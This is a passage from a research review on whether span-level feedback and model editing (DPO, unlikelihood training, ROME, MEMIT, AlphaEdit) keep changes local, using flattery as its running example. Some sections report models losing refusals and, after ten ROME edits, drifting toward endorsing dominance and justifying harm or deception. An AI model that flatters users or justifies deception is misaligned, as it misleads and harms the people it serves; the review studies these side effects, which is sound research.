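$$\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w)\|^2 - \nabla\log\pi(y_w)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_l)$$

The preferred response loses probability whenever its gradient has a larger inner product with the rejected response's gradient than with itself. In the sketch, the inner product is 1.2 with the rejected response's gradient and 1 with itself, so "No" fell by 0.2.

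Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and in those cases another model picked the better one. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell about as much on held-out prompts.

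This looks like a warning for span-level feedback, because a response and its corrected version are about as similar as two responses can be. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), which used pairs differing by a single phrase, treats such minimal differences as a known cause of displacement and avoids standard DPO for that reason. But the number of changed words seems to be a poor guide. Razin and colleagues ranked ordinary preference pairs by how many edits separated the two responses, and the ranking didn't predict displacement. A ranking by similarity of hidden embeddings did. They call this measure the CHES score:

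$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k} h^-_{k}\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

where $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the model's hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred and the rejected response. For all the models they tested, subsets of the data with higher scores lost more probability on their preferred responses.

They do not claim that harmful displacement is universal. DPO has improved many models, their models were small, and their theory describes the change at one instant of training, not over a whole run. Similar failures have since appeared outside DPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examined models learning to use search tools by reinforcement learning. Correct actions could lose probability when the incorrect ones were unlikely and the model represented the two similarly.

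### Remedies

Some remedies change the training data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates no longer dropped. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did. Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland trained the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. This raises the probability of the rejected responses, so penalizing them has a weaker squeezing effect. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT, as judge, preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

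Other work changes the training objective. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the squeezing to rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the preferred ones, and reduces their contribution to the gradient. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to keep plausible alternatives from losing too much probability as the dominant one gains it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that it proves is necessary but not sufficient for a loss to avoid displacement. In experiments, a loss that meets this condition reduced displacement.

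*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) bears most directly on granularity. It found that a significant part of displacement comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, lowering the probability of the whole response. Adding a regularization term that acts on these tokens reduced the problem. This is a reason to treat tokens differently during training, but the term identifies tokens by changes in their probability, which a reviewer marking flattery cannot see in the text.

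Most of these methods aim to keep the preferred response, or a range of alternatives, from losing too much probability. Protecting the preferred response does not by itself remove other versions of the fault. In the table's last column, the neutral opening gains 0.44, but the flattering paraphrase falls only from 0.30 to 0.27.

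## Experiments that train on marked spans

Theory leaves open how much spillover marked spans cause in practice. A direct test would train copies of one model against the same fault, using feedback of different granularities, until the fault was equally rare in each copy. It would then compare the copies on unmarked behaviour, including dispositions such as honesty and deference. None of the following studies did all of this. Some varied granularity with the target held fixed. Some measured off-target change, but only as fluency, similarity to the model's old outputs, accuracy on other questions, or the target behaviour appearing where it wasn't wanted. None measured values or dispositions, which is the main gap in the evidence on localized feedback.

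The studies still provide evidence about how far the effect of a mark spreads through a model's text. They also suggest that how training treats unmarked text matters about as much as the marks.

### Penalties on repeated words

Early token-level penalties needed no human reviewer. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted language models to stop repeating themselves. When their model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy was to treat every earlier token in a passage as a bad candidate for the next one, unless it was the token that a human had actually written there. At each position the loss is

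$$-\alpha \sum_{c} \log\left(1 - p(c)\right) - \log p(x_t)$$

where $c$ runs over the bad candidates, $x_t$ is the human's token and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the loss specifies where at least some of the lost probability should go.

The logits of the other tokens at that position change too. Welleck and colleagues worked out that, with $\alpha = 1$ and a single bad candidate, these logits all rise if the candidate's probability is above 0.5 and fall if it is below. For example, the logit of another token with probability 0.05 gets a push of +0.15 if the candidate has probability 0.8, and −0.04 if the candidate has probability 0.2.

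These marks also penalize common words like "the", because such words have nearly always occurred earlier in the passage. This is an early example of one mark training against two features at once, repetition and common words. Welleck and colleagues welcomed the second effect because models overuse common words. The resulting text was less repetitive and less dull. To check for off-target changes, they measured how well the model still predicted human text and found little change.

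### One reward per response against one per sentence

Wu and colleagues ran a clean comparison of granularity when they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. An automatic toxicity detector, Perspective, supplied all the rewards. One version of the training paid a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity $T$ of the whole text. The other paid a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity that the sentence removed or added:

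$$r_j = T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

These rewards sum to the toxicity of an empty text minus the toxicity of the whole text, because the intermediate terms cancel. This sum equals the single reward plus a constant, so the two versions train towards the same target and differ only in where the reward arrives.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Diversity of three-word sequences |
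| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.931 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.926 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.932 |

Sentence-level rewards reduced toxicity further and did less damage to fluency. Since the totals are the same, the finer rewards probably helped by reducing noise, as proponents of finer credit assignment predict. This is the best evidence from these experiments that finer feedback by itself can reduce an unintended change, but it is limited because the texts were at most 48 tokens long and fluency is very different from honesty.

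In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues used human marks. A small model answered factual questions from supplied passages. Crowd workers marked irrelevant or repetitive stretches and factual errors in its answers, and noted missing information. The researchers trained a reward model on each of the three kinds of feedback and used all three models in reinforcement learning. For comparison, the same workers ranked whole answers. Each task took about six minutes per question.

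Training on the rankings reduced factual errors, but the answers became more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Training on the marks avoided this side effect. Annotators preferred the mark-trained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the ranking-trained model's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. This comparison isolates the effect of localization less well than the one on toxicity, because the marks also included the type of error.

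Penalizing irrelevant text more heavily also had side effects. Doubling the relevance reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the share of sub-sentences that the reward model classified as relevant from 42.5% to 63.7%. But the share of sentences judged factually sound fell from 86.0% to 76.0%, completeness dropped sharply, and the answers became about a third shorter. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language model made more mistakes because it had learned to answer directly instead of drawing on the passages.

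The marks were probably part of the problem. The relevance reward model agreed with human labels only 69.6% of the time. All 20 disagreements in a sample concerned background information, which is sometimes padding and sometimes useful. A reward model trained on marks of flattery could have the same difficulty with praise.

### Finding the mistake inside a span

Marks usually cover some correct words as well as the errors. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) address this problem in machine translation with a method they call Training with Annotations. Professional translators had already marked the errors in about 59,000 translations from an annual competition and graded how serious each error was. Zhang and colleagues used these marks to fine-tune one model that translates English into German and another that translates Chinese into English.

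In their example, a translation contains "a blessing in disguise" where it should have "a blessing in adversity". The model happens to split "disguise" into the tokens "dis" and "guise". The translator's mark covers both, but once the model has written "dis", "guise" is the right way to continue. The mistake was to start the word. Training with Annotations therefore penalizes the probability of the span as a whole:

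$$L_{\text{span}} = -|w| \log\left(1 - P\right), \qquad P = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

The weight $|w|$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. Making any one token in the span unlikely is enough to make $P$ small, so training does not have to lower the probability of every token.

The gradient shows which tokens change most. The downward push on a token's own logit is

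$$|w|\,\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1 - p_t)$$

Suppose "dis" has probability 0.3 and "guise" has 0.99, so that $P$ is 0.297. With a weight of 1, "dis" gets a push of 0.296 and "guise" gets only 0.004. A separate unlikelihood penalty on each token would instead push "guise" harder, with 0.99 against 0.3 for "dis". Because the method gives only a small push to tokens that the context already makes nearly certain, it needs no rule about which words in a span are at fault.

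With this formula, training may hardly change a long marked sentence. If each of the ten tokens in the flattering sentence had probability 0.7, $P$ would be about 0.03, and the factor $P/(1-P)$, also about 0.03, would shrink every push. This shrinking does protect against the squeezing effect, which is worst when training penalizes unlikely text.

Unmarked tokens before the first error get ordinary supervised fine-tuning, while those after it get a coefficient of zero because they continue a text that the model should not have written.

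On German, the automatic error score fell from 4.20 to 2.94. Supervised fine-tuning on the same translations, mistakes included, brought it to 3.57, and DPO on pairs ranked by their total errors brought it to 3.79. Zhang and colleagues then added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Training | German error score | Chinese–English error score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate every token | 3.57 | 4.25 |
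| Imitate only the unmarked tokens | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Also penalize the marked spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Also ignore everything after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

More than half of the German improvement over plain imitation came from ignoring the text after the first error, and about a quarter came from the penalty. In the Chinese–English model, ignoring the later text made no difference to this score.

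Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the method that penalizes a whole translation if it contains any error. With human reference translations added to the training data, the span version did better on German (2.88 against 3.16), but the two were statistically indistinguishable on Chinese–English. Finer marks therefore did not always help, even with the behaviour they targeted. The study measured only translation quality, not off-target changes, and Zhang and colleagues say that a precise update was not their aim.

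### Rewriting the marked spans

CH-Wang and colleagues trained a model on successive rewrites of its own responses. Each rewrite fixed one disliked span and was treated as better than the version before it. Annotators marked 1,303 disliked spans in 277 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Unlike RLHF-V, which gives corrected words extra weight, the method doesn't use the marks directly in the loss. The model could also edit text outside a span if the fix required it.

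Four people then compared responses from the trained models, and CH-Wang and colleagues used those choices to calculate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess.

| Training data | Elo from human judges |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary A/B pairs of separate responses | 1465 |
| Original and first edit only | 1525 |
| Original and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
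| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The model trained on stepwise edits scored 169 Elo points higher than the one trained on A/B pairs, which on the usual scale means it would win about 73% of comparisons between them. Marking the spans added only 9% to the annotators' time. But the improvement may not come from granularity alone, because the models trained on edits, unlike the A/B model, had first learned to imitate the finished rewrites. They also used a different training loss.

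Comparing stepwise edits with full rewrites is a better test of granularity because both contain the same corrections from the same annotators. The difference was 22 points, which was not statistically significant, and it fell to 8 points when the number of pairs was equal. The benefit seems to come from good corrections, and splitting them into small steps seems to add little.

Small steps also made training less stable. DPO on stepwise edits sometimes led to what CH-Wang and colleagues call "catastrophic degeneration", a kind of failure they connect with likelihood displacement. For all the edit-based runs, a loss designed for closely matched pairs did better in validation. The researchers also suggest that a half-edited response can be inconsistent in style or purpose, and so may not be better than the version before it.

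The annotators' negligible agreement on exact spans didn't prevent a large improvement in overall quality, so exact boundaries may not be essential for improving it. Whether they affect spillover is unknown, because CH-Wang and colleagues measured only overall quality.

### How many other outputs change

The lead author of the translation study had earlier taken on the question of unintended change directly. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, define an ideal update as one that removes the unwanted outputs and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. For a single token, the solution is to set the marked token's probability to zero and scale up the rest in proportion:

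$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{1 - p_{\text{old}}(\text{marked})} \quad \text{for every unmarked } v$$

The ideal depends entirely on what the reviewer marked. In the earlier example of four openings, it would remove the marked wording but leave most replies flattering. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that similar bad words that nobody flagged could become more common.

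Targeted Negative Training trains the model towards this ideal distribution at the marked positions. At unmarked positions, it trains the model to stay close to its original probabilities for the whole vocabulary, rather than giving those tokens a coefficient of zero. When Zhang and colleagues applied older penalties to the marked tokens alone, the model produced only disfluent text after a few steps.

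They tested the method on a small model that replies to online comments. A classifier trained on human labels marked toxic spans, which appeared in 8.2% of the model's replies. After training, they counted how many replies to test comments stayed word for word the same. An update that changed only the toxic replies would leave about 92% of all replies identical. The table compares runs that cut toxicity by at least three-quarters.

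| Penalty on marked tokens | Training on unmarked tokens | Toxic replies | Identical replies | Replies with stray "??" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the log-probability | Imitate the old reply | 1.8% | 2.1% | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Imitate the old reply | 1.7% | 20.4% | 1,122 |
| Targeted | Imitate the old reply | 1.8% | 18.2% | 1 |
| Targeted | Match the old probabilities | 1.9% | 40.1% | 3 |

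All four runs used token-level marks, yet the share of replies that stayed identical ranged from 2% to 40%, although more than nine in ten had contained nothing to mark. Replacing unlikelihood with the targeted penalty removed the stray question marks but did not preserve more replies. The share of identical replies doubled only when training also matched the old probabilities on unmarked tokens. Imitating the old reply trains the model only on the tokens it produced, whereas matching the probabilities also preserves how likely it was to produce others.

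A reply's wording can change while its meaning stays the same, so testing for word-for-word identity probably overstates how much behaviour changed in ways users would care about. The measure also doesn't show how the replies changed, so a shift in tone would count the same as a harmless synonym.

The method was less successful on made-up facts in news summaries. Only one targeted variant cut them by three-quarters, and it left 7.3% of summaries unchanged, slightly fewer than unlikelihood did. With a larger, billion-parameter model, targeted training gave the better trade-off until it had removed about half of the made-up facts, but it struggled to remove more. The older penalties could go further, but they produced more garbled text. Constraining the rest of the model's behaviour more strictly can evidently interfere with the correction.

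### Measuring marked and unmarked tokens

In *STEPS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct token-level test. They note, in line with the theory, that localizing the loss does not automatically localize its effects, and then measure those effects.

Their method trains models to solve mathematical problems. A language model supplies the marks, as in *Text2Grad*. It marks the decisive steps in a solution if the answer is right, or the root mistakes if it is wrong. The marks cover at most a quarter of the tokens. The language model also names the type of step or mistake, such as a missed case. A copy of the model being trained, the teacher, receives this description as a private hint, and training pulls the model's probabilities towards the teacher's on the marked spans only. Cursor's method for coding sessions uses hints in much the same way.

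The unmarked tokens get ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same coefficient. On the marked tokens, the pull towards the teacher fades out by step 40 of 300, and GRPO gradually replaces it.

To see which tokens the guidance affected, Wang and colleagues compared three updates to the same 8-billion-parameter model: GRPO alone, GRPO with guidance on the marked spans, and guidance on every token. They recorded the log-probabilities of 22,715 tokens in eight solutions to four problems. The table shows the shifts relative to GRPO alone.

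| Guidance | Average shift on marked tokens | Average size of shift on unmarked tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On marked spans only | +0.088 | 0.00052 |
| On every token | +0.082 | 0.02425 |

A shift of 0.088 makes a token about 9% more probable, and a shift of 0.00052 changes its probability by about 0.05%. Span guidance therefore had its full effect on the marked tokens and almost none on the others.

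The contrast with all-token guidance is weaker evidence than it looks, because all-token guidance trains the unmarked tokens directly, so their larger shift isn't spillover. The shift of 0.00052 on unmarked tokens when only the marked spans are trained does measure spillover. It is about 170 times smaller than the shift on the marked tokens, which is evidence that the effects of a marked span can stay near the span, even though all tokens share the same weights.

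It is doubtful how far this result carries over to flattery. The marked tokens in this test were good steps that training made more likely, and penalizing tokens displaces probability in ways that encouraging them does not. The test also covered only mathematical problems. Because the baseline is GRPO, the comparison does not show any change that GRPO itself makes to the model.

Wang and colleagues included one test outside mathematics, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The original model answered 58.3% correctly. GRPO alone reduced this to 53.9%, but the model with span guidance stayed at 58.3%. Two existing methods that guide every token reduced it to 39.9% and 37.3%. Those methods differ from *STEPS* in other ways, but applying the same guidance to every token on the same schedule also damaged this off-target ability more than guiding only the marked spans did.

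The target itself improved too. Average accuracy over five benchmarks, including the science questions, rose from 78.8% with GRPO to 81.5% with span guidance. A smaller model gives some idea of how much text to mark:

| Share of tokens that guidance may cover | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (GRPO alone) | 57.7% |
| 10% | 58.2% |
| 25% | 60.2% |
| 50% | 56.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Still, marking fewer tokens did not steadily improve results, and at the same 25% coverage, marking actual mistakes worked better than marking tokens at random.

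### Teaching the model where feedback does not apply

Stephan and colleagues tried to teach a model the scope of its feedback, using written instructions in place of marks. Their method, C3PO, starts from one sentence of feedback, such as the request for code alone in answer to Python questions. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope prompts to go with it. Unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset. For the in-scope prompts, the model revises its own answers to follow the feedback, and the revised answer becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair. For all the other prompts, the model trains on its own original answers:

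$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

The last two terms penalize change where the feedback does not apply, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. In the flattery case, the near-scope prompts might be business plans that deserve praise. They would show the model where the feedback does not apply, which a mark on a sentence leaves out.

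Stephan and colleagues tried 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They scored how much better each new answer followed the feedback than the original answer did, using simple rules where possible and GPT-4 elsewhere. On prompts where the feedback didn't apply, any rise or fall in this score counted against the model.

| Method | Improvement in scope | Change out of scope |
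| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt, no training | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitating revised answers in scope and original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The last two rows differ only in the two added terms. Those terms cut out-of-scope change by about 70%, and the model also followed the feedback better where it applied. With plain imitation, however, the same kind of protection against out-of-scope change made the model follow the feedback less well.

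More restraint is not always better, either. When Stephan and colleagues required the model to match its full original probabilities on out-of-scope prompts, it followed the feedback much less well on in-scope ones. Targeted Negative Training did benefit from this kind of matching when reducing toxicity, but it applied the matching to unmarked tokens in the same replies. The right amount of restraint seems to depend on what the model is being taught and on the prompts used to preserve its other behaviour.

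C3PO can only preserve behaviour that someone thought to include in its training data, and its evaluation has the same limit. Stephan and colleagues counted spillover only when the requested behaviour appeared where it did not belong. If the training had also made the model curt or less honest, their scores might not have changed.

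## Model editing: side effects of changing one fact

In model editing, researchers localize a change in the weights instead of in the text, by calculating a change to one small part of the network that would alter a single fact and applying it directly. If changing only a few weights were enough to keep a change in behaviour local, these edits should leave unrelated answers unchanged. Side effects are also easier to check for facts than for flattery, because it is usually clear which other answers should change and which should not.

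Much of the evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns small models, mostly with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the exact numbers are out of date. Work from 2025 and 2026 has fixed some of the problems and found others.

### How a rank-one edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), the best-known model-editing method. Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on each token separately. ROME treats one matrix in a feed-forward module, $W$, as a lookup table. A vector $k$, the key, represents the subject, and the product $Wk$, the value, represents the information retrieved about it. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle takes four steps.

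1. Choose a layer. The researchers run the model on a prompt about the Space Needle, then run it again with noise in the subject's name, so that it loses the answer. They restore one internal state at a time to see which ones bring back "Seattle", a procedure they call causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, feed-forward modules in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name, so the edit goes there.
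2. Compute the key, $k_*$. This is the module's internal activation at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over a set of short random texts that precede the name.
3. Compute the new value, $v_*$. An optimizer searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
4. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

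The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other keys use. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row.

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key $k$. Its value changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, the edited key is (1, 0) and another subject has the key (0.6, 0.8). That subject then gets 60% of the change intended for the Space Needle. As with gradients, spillover depends on overlap inside the network, regardless of topic.

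### The three usual tests

Researchers usually test whether an edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about other subjects stay the same. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to test all three. For the last test, they chose similar subjects for which the old answer is true, since an edit is most likely to affect those. For example, when they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, ROME did not change the model's description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, while a rival method, MEND, made the model describe him as a medical scientist.

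The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL preferred the right answer, which is the new answer in the first two columns and the old answer in the third.

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
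| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

On these scores ROME looks almost free of side effects.

CounterFact's third test was too easy. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. Once a prompt had mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They then repeated the test, putting a statement of the edited fact before each prompt. For instance, a prompt about Montesquieu's native language began with the false claim that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. MEMIT, in the table below, is a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

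| GPT-2 XL | Similar subjects, usual test | Same test, edit mentioned first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 78% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 71% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% |

Part of the drop comes from the prompts, because the unedited model's score also falls, but only by 26 points, compared with 62 for ROME. Limited fine-tuning goes from the lowest score of the three methods on the usual test to the highest on the harder one.

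*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (February 2025) reports the same problem. After a ROME edit, GPT-J wrongly gave the new answer in over half of the test cases where the edited subject appeared in the context. MEMIT also failed significantly.

### What should change along with a fact

An edit that changed only one answer would also be wrong, because changing a fact changes others that follow from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. One example edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

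| Question after the edit | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to include Prince |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Changes to include Carminowe's |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes, because Prince founded it |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Changes, because this is Prince's full name |
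| Is Tyka Nelson Prince's sibling? | Stays the same |
| Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that depended on facts the model could state correctly before editing. Average accuracy after editing was still between 38% and 66%. Models nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject. They did much worse on logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects, which have more facts depending on them. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical-consequence questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

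The same edits also changed facts they should have left alone. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 correctly answered questions like the one about Prince's mother only 37.6% of the time. An edit can therefore fail to update facts that follow from it and still damage unrelated facts about the same subject, so more spillover to some facts does not imply better generalization to others.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, with a phrase such as "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it scored 29 points higher than ROME, a weight-editing method. The model could evidently infer many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so inability alone does not explain why it missed consequences after weight editing.

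The inner-product formula for gradients suggests a reason. Training on one fact affects the model's predictions about a related fact only if their gradients overlap, and logical implication doesn't guarantee that they do. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) studies ripple effects by measuring the similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and of related knowledge. Editing methods still have trouble with logical consequences, which *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the most challenging category. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that writing the same edit into six layers of GPT-J began to damage the standard scores.

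### One edit, a hundred edits, ten thousand edits

Testing an edited model only on other facts can miss damage to abilities beyond factual recall. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and measured eight abilities, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. Performance fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. With one method, a single edit that changed less than 1% of the parameters reduced LLaMA-1's performance to nearly zero on every task.

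In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit could also make a model collapse, leaving it unable to write coherent text. This happened with 77 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b, too small a fraction of the dataset to show up in averages.

Two edits to GPT-2 XL show that the usual locality test can be badly misleading. The first changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It got a perfect locality score, yet the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 68 to 6,275 and its accuracy on a common-sense test fell to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The second changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto. It scored zero on locality, but perplexity and common-sense accuracy barely changed.

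*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced these single-edit collapses to ROME's official code, which used two inconsistent versions of the key in the update formula. Using one version throughout prevented the collapses, so they are poor evidence that changing one fact must harm a model. Yang and colleagues also found that 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row lowered Llama2-7b's common-sense accuracy only from 78.5% to 78.0%.

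Accumulated damage has been harder to get rid of. *AlphaEdit* (2024) proposed a fix that looks airtight on paper. Collect the keys of facts worth preserving in a matrix $K_0$, and project every update onto the directions at right angles to all of them, known as the null space. If $P$ is that projection, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the preserved facts return exactly the same values as before, however large the edit. In the terms of the tangent-space theorem, the method tries to bring the overlap down to zero.

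Liu, Liu and Li (2026) explain in *BetaEdit* why this fails in practice. With enough preserved keys, some key points at least slightly in every direction, so no direction is completely free. AlphaEdit treats barely used directions as free, so each edit leaks a little into the preserved facts. The leakage grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which makes no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues' version penalizes the leakage and takes earlier edits into account. It remained effective after 10,000 edits, by which point existing editors typically had almost no success with new facts and had severely damaged the model.

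In an independent check, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that after 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B gave the new answer in 99% of cases, but its score on similar subjects had dropped from 89.5% to 69.0%. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also worsened the models' refusal behaviour on XSTest, a safety benchmark, although the edits concerned only facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (October 2026) still described null-space protection as approximate.

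### Ten edits and a shift in moral answers

Damage to refusals after thousands of edits could be part of a general decline. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in character after only ten ROME edits to Llama3-8B. They gave the original and edited models the same prompts and collected free-form answers. A language model read some of the answers and proposed a description of how the two versions differed. A judge model then used the description to guess which version had written new answers, and the description counted only if the guesses beat chance by a statistically reliable margin.

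On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 descriptions passed. The edited model drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, which fits the edits, one of which had Tirana, Albania's capital, as its new answer. The model was also more likely to endorse maximizing utility and dominance, and to justify harm or deception. A standard test comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the same kind of prompts had shown almost no change.

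This is the closest that editing research comes to the fourth result in the flattery example, a change of disposition, but the evidence is only suggestive. The differences were small. Given one answer from each version, the judge ranked them correctly about 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Pope and colleagues did not test themes such as "ethical drift", which a language model produced by summarizing the descriptions that passed. A model that wanders off the question may also seem to endorse things it would otherwise reject, so some of the ethical drift could be incoherence. However, the procedure doesn't find moral drift everywhere, because no description passed on these prompts for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

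### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME is based on the assumption that locating a fact helps in editing it. Meng and colleagues took it as support that edits worked best, on average, in the middle layers identified by causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly and edited each one at several layers. If location mattered, each edit should work best where tracing had located that fact.

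The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location might be expected to matter more, but the tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

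They suggest that a change in one layer can override information the model picks up in others. Causal tracing would then still correctly locate the information, while editing depends on where a change takes effect. Their result also held when they measured success by how well an edit left similar subjects alone, so knowing where a fact was did not help keep the change local either.

Other kinds of locality also don't guarantee that behaviour changes only locally. For example, a ROME edit changes one matrix in one layer but can still alter answers about unrelated people.

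In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied a setting closer to feedback, because they used gradient training and taught models behaviours as well as facts. They trained LoRA matrices in either all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or a quarter of them. In the behavioural task, the model learned rules for how to respond in particular contexts, and the tests included similar-looking prompts where the rules did not apply.

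| Layers trained | Learned the rule | Extended it to new cases | Withheld it where it did not apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Middle quarter | 88.0% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Last quarter | 93.1% | 87.5% | 64.2% |

Training fewer layers did not contain the behaviour better. Training only the last quarter of the layers contained it much less well, because the model learned the behaviour better than it learned when not to use it. Training the middle layers also contained the behaviour better than training the last ones in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested.

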